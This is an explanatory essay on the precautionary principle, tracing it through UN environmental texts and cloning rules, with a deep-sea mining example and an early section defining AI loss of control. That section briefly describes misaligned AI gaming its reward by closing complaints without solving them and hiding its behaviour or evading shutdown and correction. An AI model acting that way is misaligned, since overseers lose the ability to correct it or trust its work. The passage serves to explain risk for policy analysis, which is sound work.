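# The precautionary principle and the risk of losing control of advanced AI

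## The precautionary principle and loss of control, defined

The precautionary principle is a rule for dealing with dangers that science has not yet confirmed. In its most common form, it states that where an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against that harm. The rule comes from environmental law, and much of its appeal comes from past cases in which delay did harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, opens with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported injuries from asbestos dust in 1898, a century before the British government decided to ban white asbestos.

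The question of whether to act on a risk before there is proof now also applies to artificial intelligence. Advanced AI systems might come to act outside anyone's control, and people might be unable to regain it or able to do so only at great cost. Researchers call this loss of control. Neither "loss of control" nor "the precautionary principle" has a settled definition, and much depends on which definition a speaker is using.

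### The parts of the rule

Versions of the principle differ widely in wording but less in structure. In 1999 the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin identified four elements that many of them share. Sandin (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution*, combines them in one conditional: if there is a threat, and the threat is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. The fourth element, which Sandin calls the command, determines whether people may, should or must act.

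One of Sandin's everyday examples is a chemical that may or may not be toxic. Under one possible workplace rule, anyone handling an untested chemical that might burn the skin should wear rubber gloves. If the rule covered any discomfort, not just burns, workers would need gloves for nearly everything in the cupboard. If it applied only after a test on a similar chemical had given cause for concern, it would no longer cover most untested chemicals. If workers had to leave the bottle shut instead of wearing gloves, the work would stop. And if "should" became "may", gloves would be optional.

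Serious policy proposals differ in the same ways. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (Steel, 2014) gives two examples. Under one version, the mere possibility of irreversible harm is enough to ban an activity. The other requires some scientific evidence of such harm, and the response is to switch to a feasible alternative if one exists. A person can accept the second version and still think the first is absurd.

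Some writers count three parts rather than four. Neil Manson's 2002 analysis, as summarised in Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), has a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. Steel also uses three parts and treats the fourth, the force of the rule, as a separate matter. He first establishes what the principle recommends, then asks how far anyone is bound to follow it. The fourth part is still useful for legal purposes, because disputes are often entirely about whether a government may restrict an activity or must restrict it.

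Of the other three, the knowledge condition is the hardest to set. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, the rule covers every risky activity. If the rule requires a lot of evidence, it stops applying in the uncertain cases it was written for, as Turner and Hartzell point out. They also find the remedy vague. "Precautionary measures" can mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, or arranging in advance to repair it, and many versions do not specify who must take the measures or pay for them.

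### Precaution, prevention and kinds of ignorance

Prevention is action against a harm whose cause and likelihood people already know, while precaution is action taken before they know them. According to the European Environment Agency's 2013 chapter *More or less precaution?*, governments could have taken precautionary action against smoking in the 1950s and 1960s, when it was a likely hazard, but by the 1990s the harm was known and only prevention was possible. *Precautionary principle* (2021), a page by Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, explains that German law similarly distinguishes precaution from "danger prevention", which applies once damage is foreseeable with a reasonable degree of probability.

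Science for Environment Policy's *The precautionary principle* (2017), a briefing for the European Commission, acknowledges that nobody can draw a sharp line between precaution and prevention, because science always contains some doubt. People draw the line differently in ordinary speech. For Sandin, a stunt pilot who wears a parachute takes a precaution, but someone who wears one to jump from 13,000 feet does not, because that person would almost certainly die without it. In this usage, measures against a small and well-measured risk count as precaution, though most lawyers would call them prevention.

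The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* defines the more exact terms that decision theorists use for the states of knowledge involved. The examples in this table come from the European Environment Agency.

| State | Possible outcomes | Probabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Known | Asbestos and lung disease, since 1965 |
| Uncertainty | Known | Unknown, or too imprecise to rely on | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance in people, since 1969 |
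| Ignorance | Not all known | Unknown | Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer, before 1974 |

These labels describe what people know at a given date, so a hazard can move between them. Before 1959, the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, belonged in the bottom row. The agency reserves the word "precaution" for ignorance and calls action under uncertainty "precautionary prevention". Few others follow this usage. The glossary in *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), an analysis for the European Parliament, allows for precautionary measures under both uncertainty and ignorance.

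A harm that is uncertain in this sense must still have some evidence behind it. Sandin describes a factory worker who dances at the gates each morning to appease the spirits in a dangerous chemical. The worker intends to avoid harm, but the dance is not a precaution, because a precaution requires good reasons, not just a personal belief, to think that the harm might occur and that the measure would help prevent it. According to Science for Environment Policy, European courts similarly do not accept purely hypothetical risks as grounds for invoking the principle.

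The disabling of a London water pump in 1854 illustrates the kind of evidence that can justify precaution. John Snow, a physician, found that virtually all of 83 people who had died of cholera around Golden Square had drawn water from the Broad Street pump. He recommended disabling it, and the authorities removed its handle the next day. Most experts blamed bad air, and the Royal College of Physicians rejected his theory as untenable. Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the cholera bacterium in Germany until 30 years later. Snow had a strong correlation but no mechanism, and if he was wrong, some residents would have been angry about having to walk farther for water. The European Environment Agency puts most weight on comparing the consequences of acting unnecessarily with those of failing to act.

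### Weak and strong versions

Under the weak version of the principle, uncertainty is not an excuse for inaction. The usual example is the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the strong version, an activity must stop, or may not start, until someone has shown that it is safe.

The weak version rules out only one argument against taking precautions, that the science is uncertain. Turner and Hartzell observe that someone who takes no precautions at all still complies with the Rio wording, provided that they never give scientific uncertainty as their reason. A government that refuses to regulate because regulation costs too much, for example, has not breached it.

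The principle can also be read in many ways between these two. Bourguignon sets out three readings, which are that uncertainty does not justify inaction, that it justifies action, and that it makes regulation necessary until the absence of hazard has been proven. Some 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the Wingspread Statement in the United States in 1998. It falls somewhere in the stronger half of this range. It calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, but it does not prescribe a ban.

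Authors also disagree about which versions of the principle count as "strong". Steel uses the word for any version that requires precaution against every scientifically plausible and serious hazard, whatever form the precaution takes. This is much milder than requiring a halt until someone proves safety, so refuting the halt requirement does not by itself refute Steel's version.

Applied to AI, the weak version would rule out the common reply that governments should wait because nobody has yet proved the danger. It would not by itself determine what they should do. The strong version would bar a company from building a system until the company had shown that people could keep control of it.

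### From German air-pollution law to the North Sea

The principle took shape in West Germany in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from *Vorsorge*, which roughly means foresight or taking care in advance. Scientists and officials there were trying to explain *Waldsterben*, the dying of the forests, and suspected air pollution among other causes. The European Environment Agency traces the principle to the German Clean Air Act of 1974, as elaborated in a 1985 report. Its elements included acting before full proof, research to detect hazards early, a general reduction of the burden on the environment, and a requirement that the costs of action not be out of proportion to the likely benefits. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, dates the German legislation to the 1960s and 1970s.

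Some of this breadth disappeared in translation. Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen argues in a chapter of *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994) that *Vorsorge* means much more than "foresight planning". The tradition behind it centred on good household management, in which the state, the economy and the individual manage change together. The German government made the principle a guide for its environmental policy in a 1976 report and again in its 1986 guidelines.

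By then the principle had started to spread. Aronson dates the first English-language documents that mention a precautionary approach to 1982. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer mentioned "precautionary measures" in its preamble in 1985. In 1987 the ministers of the North Sea states went further and declared that a precautionary approach to the most dangerous substances "may require action" before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. Their declaration contains all four of Sandin's parts: a threat from certain substances, evidence short of absolute clarity, controls on what enters the sea, and a command no stronger than "may".

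### What loss of control means

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, surveyed the literature and found no agreed definition of loss of control. The definitions mostly describe people losing the ability to direct or stop increasingly capable AI systems, but they differ on how capable such a system must be. Some refer to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine".

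Definitions of loss of control also differ over whether people can regain it. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment with contributors from many countries, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act does not imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition. Read literally, it covers any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which happens fairly often.

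Stix and colleagues respond by distinguishing degrees. They took 12 concrete scenarios from the literature and placed them on two scales: severity, which covers how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. Three groups came out of this:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. The damage stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
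- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the example.

The scales run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, with economic impact as a proxy for both qualities, and the boundaries are not meant to be exact. The scheme is more useful as vocabulary than as measurement. It leaves out human disempowerment, which was judged too uncertain, so it has no obvious place for a future in which people survive but never again decide anything important. This omission is significant because the precautionary principle is concerned with irreversible harm.

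The opening definition of loss of control covers the bounded and strict degrees but excludes deviation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also grades the problem, using a severity scale. At the top level, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work, but limited containment may still be possible. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI models gain influence over social and economic decisions. If so, it may have no clear starting date. Researchers are still working on methods for assessing the risk, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a section to them.

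Misuse differs from loss of control. A criminal who has an AI system write malicious software still controls the system, and the problem is the criminal's aims. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, since someone could deliberately set a system loose. In an ordinary malfunction, the system fails, and its operators switch it off and repair it. Stix and colleagues count faults of this kind among the possible triggers of loss of control, so the distinction depends on whether the operators can still switch the system off and undo the damage, rather than on what caused the failure.

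The other trigger is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This can happen because the developers specified the wrong goal. For example, a system rewarded for closing complaints may learn to close them without solving anything. It can also happen when the specification was sound, if the system learned a different goal that produced the same behaviour in training but leads to different behaviour later. Developers correct most such errors once they notice them, but the worry is that a sufficiently capable system could resist correction. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if nobody shuts it down or retrains it, so a capable system with a wrong goal could hide its behaviour or evade shutdown without any malice or any wish to survive for its own sake.

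The amount of harm also depends on the system's surroundings, including what equipment and accounts it can reach and what it may do without asking. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and capability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. They expect competition to push society towards that state unless governments and companies deliberately manage the pressure. They think solving alignment would not make this state safe, because nobody can guarantee that an ordinary malfunction will never occur.

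## Precaution in UN environmental declarations

Arguments for applying precaution to AI often take their wording from environmental texts. For example, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must regulate AI, and they take their definition of the principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Rio is one of several UN environmental texts. The earliest has no precaution clause, another would stop many activities outright, and the rest fall between these two. A single verb or adjective often accounts for the difference.

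### Stockholm and the World Charter for Nature

Governments met in Stockholm in June 1972 for the first UN conference on the environment. In the United Nations' *Stockholm Declaration* (1972), they acknowledged that human power over nature, "wrongly or heedlessly applied", could do "incalculable harm". The declaration's best-known rule, Principle 21, gives states a sovereign right to exploit their own resources. It also makes them responsible for ensuring that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states, or of areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas.

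This is a rule of prevention. It covers damage but gives no instruction for when people still disagree about whether an activity is damaging. Principle 6 has the same gap. It requires a halt to discharges of toxic substances that exceed the environment's capacity to render them harmless, so that ecosystems do not suffer "serious or irreversible damage". The Rio Declaration reuses that phrase, but the 1972 rule works only if somebody knows how much the environment can absorb.

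Ten years later governments went much further with the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), which passed on 28 October by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. Algeria, Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil were among those that abstained. Sands and Galizzi (2012), in *UN General Assembly Resolution 37/7 on a World Charter for Nature*, identify the United States as the only country to vote against it.

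Under paragraph 11 of the United Nations text, states must avoid activities that are likely to cause irreversible damage to nature. Activities that are likely to pose a significant risk need an "exhaustive examination" first, and their proponents must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Paragraph 11(b) adds that where the potential adverse effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

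No later UN text of comparable standing is as strict as this clause. Taken literally, it would stop most sizable new dams and chemical plants, because they all have some effects that nobody fully understands in advance. But it applies only to activities that are already likely to pose a significant risk, not those whose danger is merely conceivable. The drafters also wrote "should not proceed", which is weaker than the "shall" used almost everywhere else in the paragraph. The Charter is a General Assembly resolution and does not bind states, and Sands and Galizzi note that it depends on national legislation and international practice to give its principles effect.

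### The island states' argument of 1991

The next texts date from a period when governments were also negotiating a climate convention, in talks that opened in Washington on 4 February 1991. On the second day, Robert van Lierop, UN ambassador of the Pacific state of Vanuatu, replied to governments that wanted conclusive proof of climate change before acting. He said island countries did not have the luxury of waiting for it: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Van Lierop was the first chair of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a negotiating group that Pacific, Caribbean and Indian Ocean countries had founded in 1990 (Morgan, Carter and Manoa, 2024, *Leading from the Frontline*).

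He argued that waiting makes sense only if people can learn first and act afterwards. For an atoll that rises only a few metres above the sea, conclusive evidence of a dangerous rise in sea level could be the loss of the land itself, and no later policy would bring it back. The argument therefore applies only when the harm is irreversible and the proof would arrive too late to prevent it. Where clear warning signs come early enough, waiting can still be reasonable.

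Van Lierop also had evidence for the danger. In 1990 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had confirmed that human activities were driving global warming. It predicted that sea levels would rise 20 centimetres by 2030, and found that people in low-lying island nations could lose much of their beaches and arable land. It was uncertain how far and how fast the sea would rise, and how soon the islands would become uninhabitable. Druzin and colleagues compare Van Lierop's argument to that of AI researchers who fear that conclusive proof of an existential threat would come too late. They note that the scientific consensus on the human cause of climate change was less robust in the early 1990s than it is today. The comparison holds for the timing of proof, but it does not by itself establish that the evidence on AI is as good as the IPCC's was.

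The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) tried to write the precautionary principle into the climate treaty. Its June 1991 draft, *The 1991 Proposal on Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1991), lists a "need to take immediate action based on the Precautionary Principle". The island states also proposed liability for past emissions and an insurance scheme for damage from climate change, according to *Thirty years on* (Weinger, 2023), which reconstructs the talks from hundreds of hours of recordings and papers submitted by delegations.

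In its paper, the United States accepted that nations could take "prudent steps" even "in the face of great uncertainty", but it opposed specific commitments to cut emissions and asked for more analysis of costs and benefits. The island states wanted such commitments, and in December 1991 AOSIS proposed that developed countries stabilise their carbon dioxide emissions at 1990 levels by 1995. The treaty that governments signed the following year has a precaution clause but nothing on compensation, and Morgan and colleagues describe its language on emissions as ambiguous.

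### Rio's Principle 15 and its qualifiers

Governments met at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 for the UN Conference on Environment and Development. Many had expected a solemn "Earth Charter" modeled on the 1982 World Charter. *Stockholm Declaration* (2014), an introductory note on the Stockholm and Rio texts, describes the result as a compromise rather than the lofty document originally envisaged. The negotiators had not settled the title in advance. A UN list of preparatory papers includes a draft that Ghana submitted for the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, and a consolidated draft by the chairman. In the title of the chairman's draft, the punctuation after "Earth Charter" is in square brackets, which UN drafters use for wording that delegations have not agreed.

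Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states "shall" widely apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". It also bars them from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

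Most of the Rio wording was already two years old. In May 1990, environment ministers from Europe and North America met in Bergen, Norway, under the UN's Economic Commission for Europe. They declared that policies "must be based on the precautionary principle", and their next lines on serious or irreversible damage and full scientific certainty are nearly identical to Rio's. The Rio declaration softened the rule by replacing "principle" with "approach" and adding references to cost and capabilities, but strengthened it by changing "should not be used" to "shall not be used".

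The words "serious or irreversible" set the threshold for the rule, mainly to exclude everyday pollution. Because of the "or", repairable damage counts if it is serious enough, such as a large oil spill. Read literally, the phrase also covers trivial damage that is irreversible, such as the felling of a single old tree, though nobody applies it that way. By 1992 the phrase had already appeared in both the Stockholm and Bergen declarations.

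The clause only stops governments from insisting on "full scientific certainty", which is a very high standard, so they may still ask for a good deal of evidence before acting. Hardly anyone in the disputes over climate change or deforestation has openly argued for doing nothing until the science was certain. The disputes have been about how much to do, given what people already know and what the measures cost, and the clause gives no guidance on that. It also sets no minimum standard of evidence. A well-supported hypothesis and a wild guess both fall short of full certainty, and only the word "threats" in Principle 15 offers any basis for distinguishing them.

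The qualifier about cost has a clearer history. Ministers at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva used "cost-effective" in a similar sentence in November 1990, six months after Bergen. Weinger found that the American and British papers in the climate talks that followed both called for "economically efficient and effective implementation". In Principle 15, the word limits the rule against postponement to cost-effective measures. A government can still delay other measures and openly give scientific uncertainty as its reason.

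The effect of the clause depends largely on what "cost-effective" means. Economists usually call a measure cost-effective if it reaches a given goal more cheaply than the alternatives. A government can apply that test to ways of protecting a fishery, for example, without deciding what the fishery is worth. Politicians often use the word more loosely, for a measure whose benefits exceed its costs. This second reading makes the clause partly circular, because a government would need to know how much damage a measure averts before it could tell whether uncertainty was a permissible reason for delay, and the amount of damage is usually what is uncertain. The first reading avoids this problem, so it fits the purpose of the clause better.

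The phrase "according to their capabilities" in Principle 15 allows poor states to do less than rich ones. In the climate talks, delegations on opposing sides asked for similar language. The United States stressed in its paper that all nations should take part in any response, "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities", which would have drawn in developing countries. The island states wanted to lighten the burden on those same countries. AOSIS's *Creating the Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1991), a statement that Vanuatu delivered that December, said that developing countries should act "in accordance with their capabilities" and with the recognition that they would need new money. Neither paper was a proposal for Principle 15 itself, but they show why the phrase was easy to agree on, since each side could read its own aim into it.

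The last softening change was to use "approach" instead of "principle". American negotiators have objected to "principle" in international declarations because the word has a special legal meaning. A principle of law can be a source of law, and a court may rely on it to uphold or strike down a decision. "Approach" sounds more like a way of working. The island states' 1991 draft had used "principle", with capital letters. Many lawyers now use the two words interchangeably, including Druzin and colleagues, who also point out that "shall" is mandatory language. But the Rio Declaration is not a treaty, so any legal force Principle 15 has must come from elsewhere.

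### Clauses in the treaties

Delegates finished the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change on 9 May 1992, a few weeks before Rio. Its Article 3(3) goes further than Principle 15, which only removes an excuse for delay, by recommending action. Before the usual sentence about scientific certainty, it states that governments "should take precautionary measures" against both the causes of climate change and its harmful effects. It also resolves the ambiguity about cost by defining cost-effective policies as those that ensure "global benefits at the lowest possible cost". However, the article uses "should" throughout, which is weaker than the "shall" in Principle 15, even though the convention is binding and the declaration is not.

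The Convention on Biological Diversity, which governments also opened for signature at Rio, has its precautionary clause in the preamble, which helps people interpret the treaty but creates no duties of its own. The clause is less demanding than Rio's Principle 15. The threat need only be one of "significant reduction or loss of biological diversity", with no mention of irreversible damage, and there is no condition about cost. The convention's secretariat prints the two passages next to each other in *Marine and Coastal Biodiversity*. The island states took part in these negotiations too. In *Climate Change*, Slade (2006), a former ambassador of Samoa who chaired AOSIS, lists the precautionary principle among the foundations of their negotiating positions.

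Governments put precaution into an operative article again in January 2000, in the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which covers trade in living modified organisms such as genetically engineered seeds. Large grain exporters, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, resisted a precaution clause in the body of the text, while the European Union and most developing countries pressed for one. Under Article 10(6), a lack of scientific certainty about an organism's potential adverse effects "shall not prevent" an importing country from taking a decision to avoid or minimise them.

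The Cartagena Protocol's precautionary clause differs from Rio's in that it gives the importing country a right to refuse a shipment on uncertain evidence, while leaving it equally free to accept. The potential effects do not have to be serious or irreversible, and the clause omits Rio's word "full" before "scientific certainty", so any gap in the relevant science is enough. The clause mainly protects a cautious government from the complaint that it has no proof. The protocol also requires a scientifically sound risk assessment, and a refusal is provisional because an exporter can ask the importing country to review its decision when new information appears.

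The most recent text is the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, usually called the High Seas Treaty. Governments adopted it in June 2023, the sixtieth ratification came in September 2025, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026. The United States, which helped to negotiate it, is not a party. Article 7 lists the principles that guide the parties, among them "the precautionary principle or precautionary approach, as appropriate". The treaty includes both terms because negotiators still could not agree on one, three decades after the Rio Declaration.

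A later article of the High Seas Treaty has more practical effect. When the effects of a planned activity are "unknown or poorly understood", the state in charge must screen it to determine whether it needs a full environmental impact assessment. The World Charter had a similar trigger forty years earlier, but under the Charter a poorly understood activity was not supposed to go ahead, while the treaty requires a first check.

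The table sorts the texts by the four parts that Sandin found in most versions of the principle.

| Text | Threat | Uncertainty | Action | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Declaration, Principle 21 (1972) | Damage to other states or common areas | Not mentioned | Ensure that activities do not cause it | A "responsibility", in a declaration |
| World Charter for Nature, paragraph 11(b) (1982) | Activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature | Effects "not fully understood" | Do not proceed | "Should", in a non-binding resolution |
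| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Lack of full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures on that ground | "Shall", in a non-binding declaration |
| Climate Convention, Article 3(3) (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Lack of full scientific certainty | Take precautionary measures, at the lowest possible cost | "Should", in a binding treaty |
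| Biodiversity Convention, preamble (1992) | Significant reduction or loss of biodiversity | Lack of full scientific certainty | Do not postpone measures on that ground | "Should", in a preamble |
| Cartagena Protocol, Article 10(6) (2000) | Potential adverse effects of a modified organism | Insufficient scientific information | Importing country may refuse or restrict the import | A right, in a binding treaty |
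| High Seas Treaty (2023) | Effects on the marine environment | Effects "unknown or poorly understood" | Screen the activity | "Shall", in a binding treaty |

The texts do not become steadily stronger or weaker over time. The second-oldest text contains the strictest instruction, but it is not legally binding. In the binding treaties, governments accepted either weak wording or modest actions, such as a screening or a right to refuse imports.

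### A deep-sea mining licence under three wordings

The wording matters a great deal for an application the US government is now considering to mine the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, on the floor of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. The zone contains an estimated 21 billion metric tons of potato-sized nodules, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026). The nodules are rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, which battery makers need. Environmental groups argue that scraping them off the seabed would damage marine ecosystems. Nobody has yet mined there on a commercial scale, so there are no observations of damage from mining on that scale.

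The zone lies in international waters. Most countries let the International Seabed Authority regulate mining there. The authority was set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, to which the United States is not a party. Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) reports that the authority had not completed its mining rules as of January 2026. In *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, Alberts and Alegría count 46 countries that want to slow or stop the industry. These countries cite possible damage, the need for more research and the lack of international rules.

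The United States has gone ahead under a 1980 domestic law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining reviews. In January 2026, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency in charge, merged the exploration and commercial mining reviews into one. The US subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied for both permits at once. Its application covers about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its April 2025 application, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

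NOAA expects to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify the application, a step before the permit itself, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If NOAA certifies it, the agency will publish a draft environmental impact statement, take comments and then make a final decision, which the company expects before the end of March 2027. Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that the administration also awarded the first exploration leases in American waters in November 2026, after a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres.

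Stockholm's Principle 21 applies to the Pacific application because the company would be acting under American control in an area beyond any country's jurisdiction. The United States would be responsible for ensuring that the mining did no damage there. But Principle 21 does not help NOAA decide in December 2026, when the extent of the damage is disputed. If NOAA issued a permit and the mining caused severe damage, the government would have failed in its responsibility and would learn this only afterwards.

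Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration offers more guidance, though it does not settle whether to grant the permit. If the threat is serious or irreversible, NOAA may not use scientific uncertainty about the harm as a reason to delay cost-effective safeguards. It could comply by granting a permit that limits how much of the seabed the machines disturb, requires monitoring, and sets a rule for stopping work. Even *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), an opinion piece in the conservative outlet PJ Media that supports keeping the application moving, calls for the review to specify what the company must measure and what would make NOAA order a pause.

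Opponents can also use Principle 15 to argue that refusing the permit is a cost-effective measure, because the industry does not exist yet and a delay would put few people out of work. The company can reply that strict conditions would protect the seabed at a lower cost than giving up the metals. Both arguments fit the text because Principle 15 is a weak version of the precautionary principle. Weak versions do not prescribe a response, as SPREP, the environment programme of the Pacific island states, notes in a paper on deep-sea mining.

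Under paragraph 11(b) of the World Charter, NOAA should refuse, because commercial seabed mining plausibly counts as an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature, and its effects are not fully understood. NOAA is still gathering evidence even on exploration, the earlier and less disruptive stage. *NOAA to study environmental effects of deep-sea mining* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NOAA announced a study of exploration's environmental effects. The company says its environmental data, gathered over more than a decade of research, are among the most comprehensive ever compiled on the nodules and their surroundings. These data would help it with the "exhaustive examination" that the Charter requires, but no amount of baseline data from an unmined seabed could meet a standard of full understanding.

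That standard gives some support to an objection from the company's chief executive, Gerard Barron, who called proposals for a moratorium "a vote against science", according to Greenpeace's *The Metals Company CEO claims destructive industry is only "picking up rocks"* (2026). If an activity must stop because its effects are unknown, but studying those effects requires the activity to go ahead, they will stay unknown. The objection has much less force against the Charter's actual words, which apply only to activities likely to pose a significant risk, so small trials and surveys could continue while commercial mining waited. An authority could review exploration first, then use the results to decide on mining.

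NOAA's merged review makes this kind of staged decision harder. The company says data from exploration will now feed directly into the review of commercial mining, while S&P Global describes the change as a reduction in environmental oversight. On 30 September 2026, two conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification of an exploration application from the same subsidiary. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the agency had not released the studies of the proposed activities' effects to the public. None of this puts the United States in breach of the World Charter, which is not legally binding and which only the United States voted against.

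## Precaution and human dignity in the rules on human cloning

Governments began to write international rules against human cloning in 1997, when nobody had shown that it was possible. Some campaigners for a halt to advanced AI cite these rules as a precedent. Although governments acted early on a danger that was still uncertain, none of the three main international texts mentions the precautionary principle. All three rest mainly on human dignity, which does not depend on scientific uncertainty.

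To make a clone, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg cell, which holds nearly all its genes, with the nucleus of a cell from an adult's body. If the egg then divides, it can grow within days into a blastocyst, an embryo in the form of a hollow ball of cells. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place this embryo in a womb to bring about a birth. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists study the embryo or turn it into a line of stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. The laboratory work is the same up to the blastocyst, and governments never agreed on whether banning one kind of cloning required banning the other.

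### Three texts without a precaution clause

The earliest text is the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights*, adopted in November 1997 by UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. Article 11 forbids "practices which are contrary to human dignity" and gives reproductive cloning as its example. This rule does not depend on how likely cloning is to cause harm or how much scientists know about it. Article 13 lists "caution" among the responsibilities of researchers, next to meticulousness and honesty, and Article 5 requires an assessment of risks and benefits before any research that affects a person's genome, but these are ordinary duties of research ethics. The preamble cites the Biodiversity Convention, which contains a precaution clause, but only to warn against political misuse of the idea of human genetic diversity.

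The only binding text of the three is the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998). It prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. "Identical" means having the same nuclear genes, so a clone counts even though a small amount of its DNA comes from the egg. According to the preamble, the deliberate creation of identical people treats them as instruments and is therefore contrary to human dignity. The word "deliberate" excludes identical twins, who occur naturally and whose dignity is not in question.

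The protocol has no expiry date and allows no exceptions. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998), which is not an authoritative interpretation, also argues that people are freer when their genes combine by chance than when someone else chooses them. Better laboratory methods would not answer that argument either. The protocol took effect in 2001, and about two dozen states have ratified it. Britain did not sign in 1998. Laurance, health editor of *The Independent*, reported that the country had not yet signed the parent convention, though its health department welcomed the protocol and considered the principles already part of British law.

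The UN Declaration on Human Cloning (United Nations, 2005) comes closer to the language of precaution. Its preamble refers to serious medical, physical, psychological and social dangers that cloning "may imply for the individuals involved", and to the urgency of preventing "potential dangers" to human dignity. The declaration clearly contains three of Sandin's four parts: a threat, an action (prohibition) and a command ("are called upon"). The words "may" and "potential" suggest the fourth, uncertainty, but the declaration has no rule about what to do when the science is incomplete. No experiment could show whether cloning endangers dignity, so further research could not remove that uncertainty.

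### From a treaty proposal to a declaration

The UN declaration began in 2001 as a proposal for a treaty, when France and Germany asked the General Assembly to start work on a ban on reproductive cloning. The Italian embryologist Severino Antinori, who had helped a 63-year-old woman give birth in 1994, had said he planned to clone a human being. That December the Assembly set up a committee to prepare a mandate for the negotiations, in a resolution co-sponsored by 50 states. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani, 2006) records that ten of those sponsors later opposed the Franco-German approach.

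The committee first met in February 2002. Every delegation opposed reproductive cloning, but some, notably Spain, wanted the treaty to cover research cloning as well. By September the two camps had set out their cases in writing, and the United Nations' *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (2002) reproduces them.

Supporters of a total ban argued that a partial one could not work. Cloning for research and cloning for reproduction differ only in purpose, they said, so once laboratories could lawfully make cloned embryos, inspectors could not easily stop someone from implanting one. They also argued that banning one kind of cloning would tacitly accept the other, and many objected to research cloning in itself because it creates embryos to destroy them. The Holy See went further and described all human cloning as "in essence reproductive".

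France and Germany replied that governments agreed only about reproductive cloning, so a wider treaty would take longer, perhaps too long. Their draft stated that a ban on reproductive cloning would not authorise other forms, and it left each state free to adopt stricter laws. Some delegations also thought it unwise to ban a line of medical research before anyone understood its value.

The strongest argument for a total ban is about enforcement, but it depends on how many states would join. In the Assembly's legal committee on 17 October 2002, Liechtenstein's delegate pointed out that a total ban would be too sweeping for many countries, which could then become safe havens for the researchers everyone wanted to stop (United Nations, *Summary record of the 16th meeting*, 2002). Germany's delegate spoke at the same meeting of a race against Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, a doctor based in the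 United States. The two men said that a woman could give birth to a clone in one or two years. The rival draft, which the United Nations had circulated in September, came from the Philippines, Spain and the United States.

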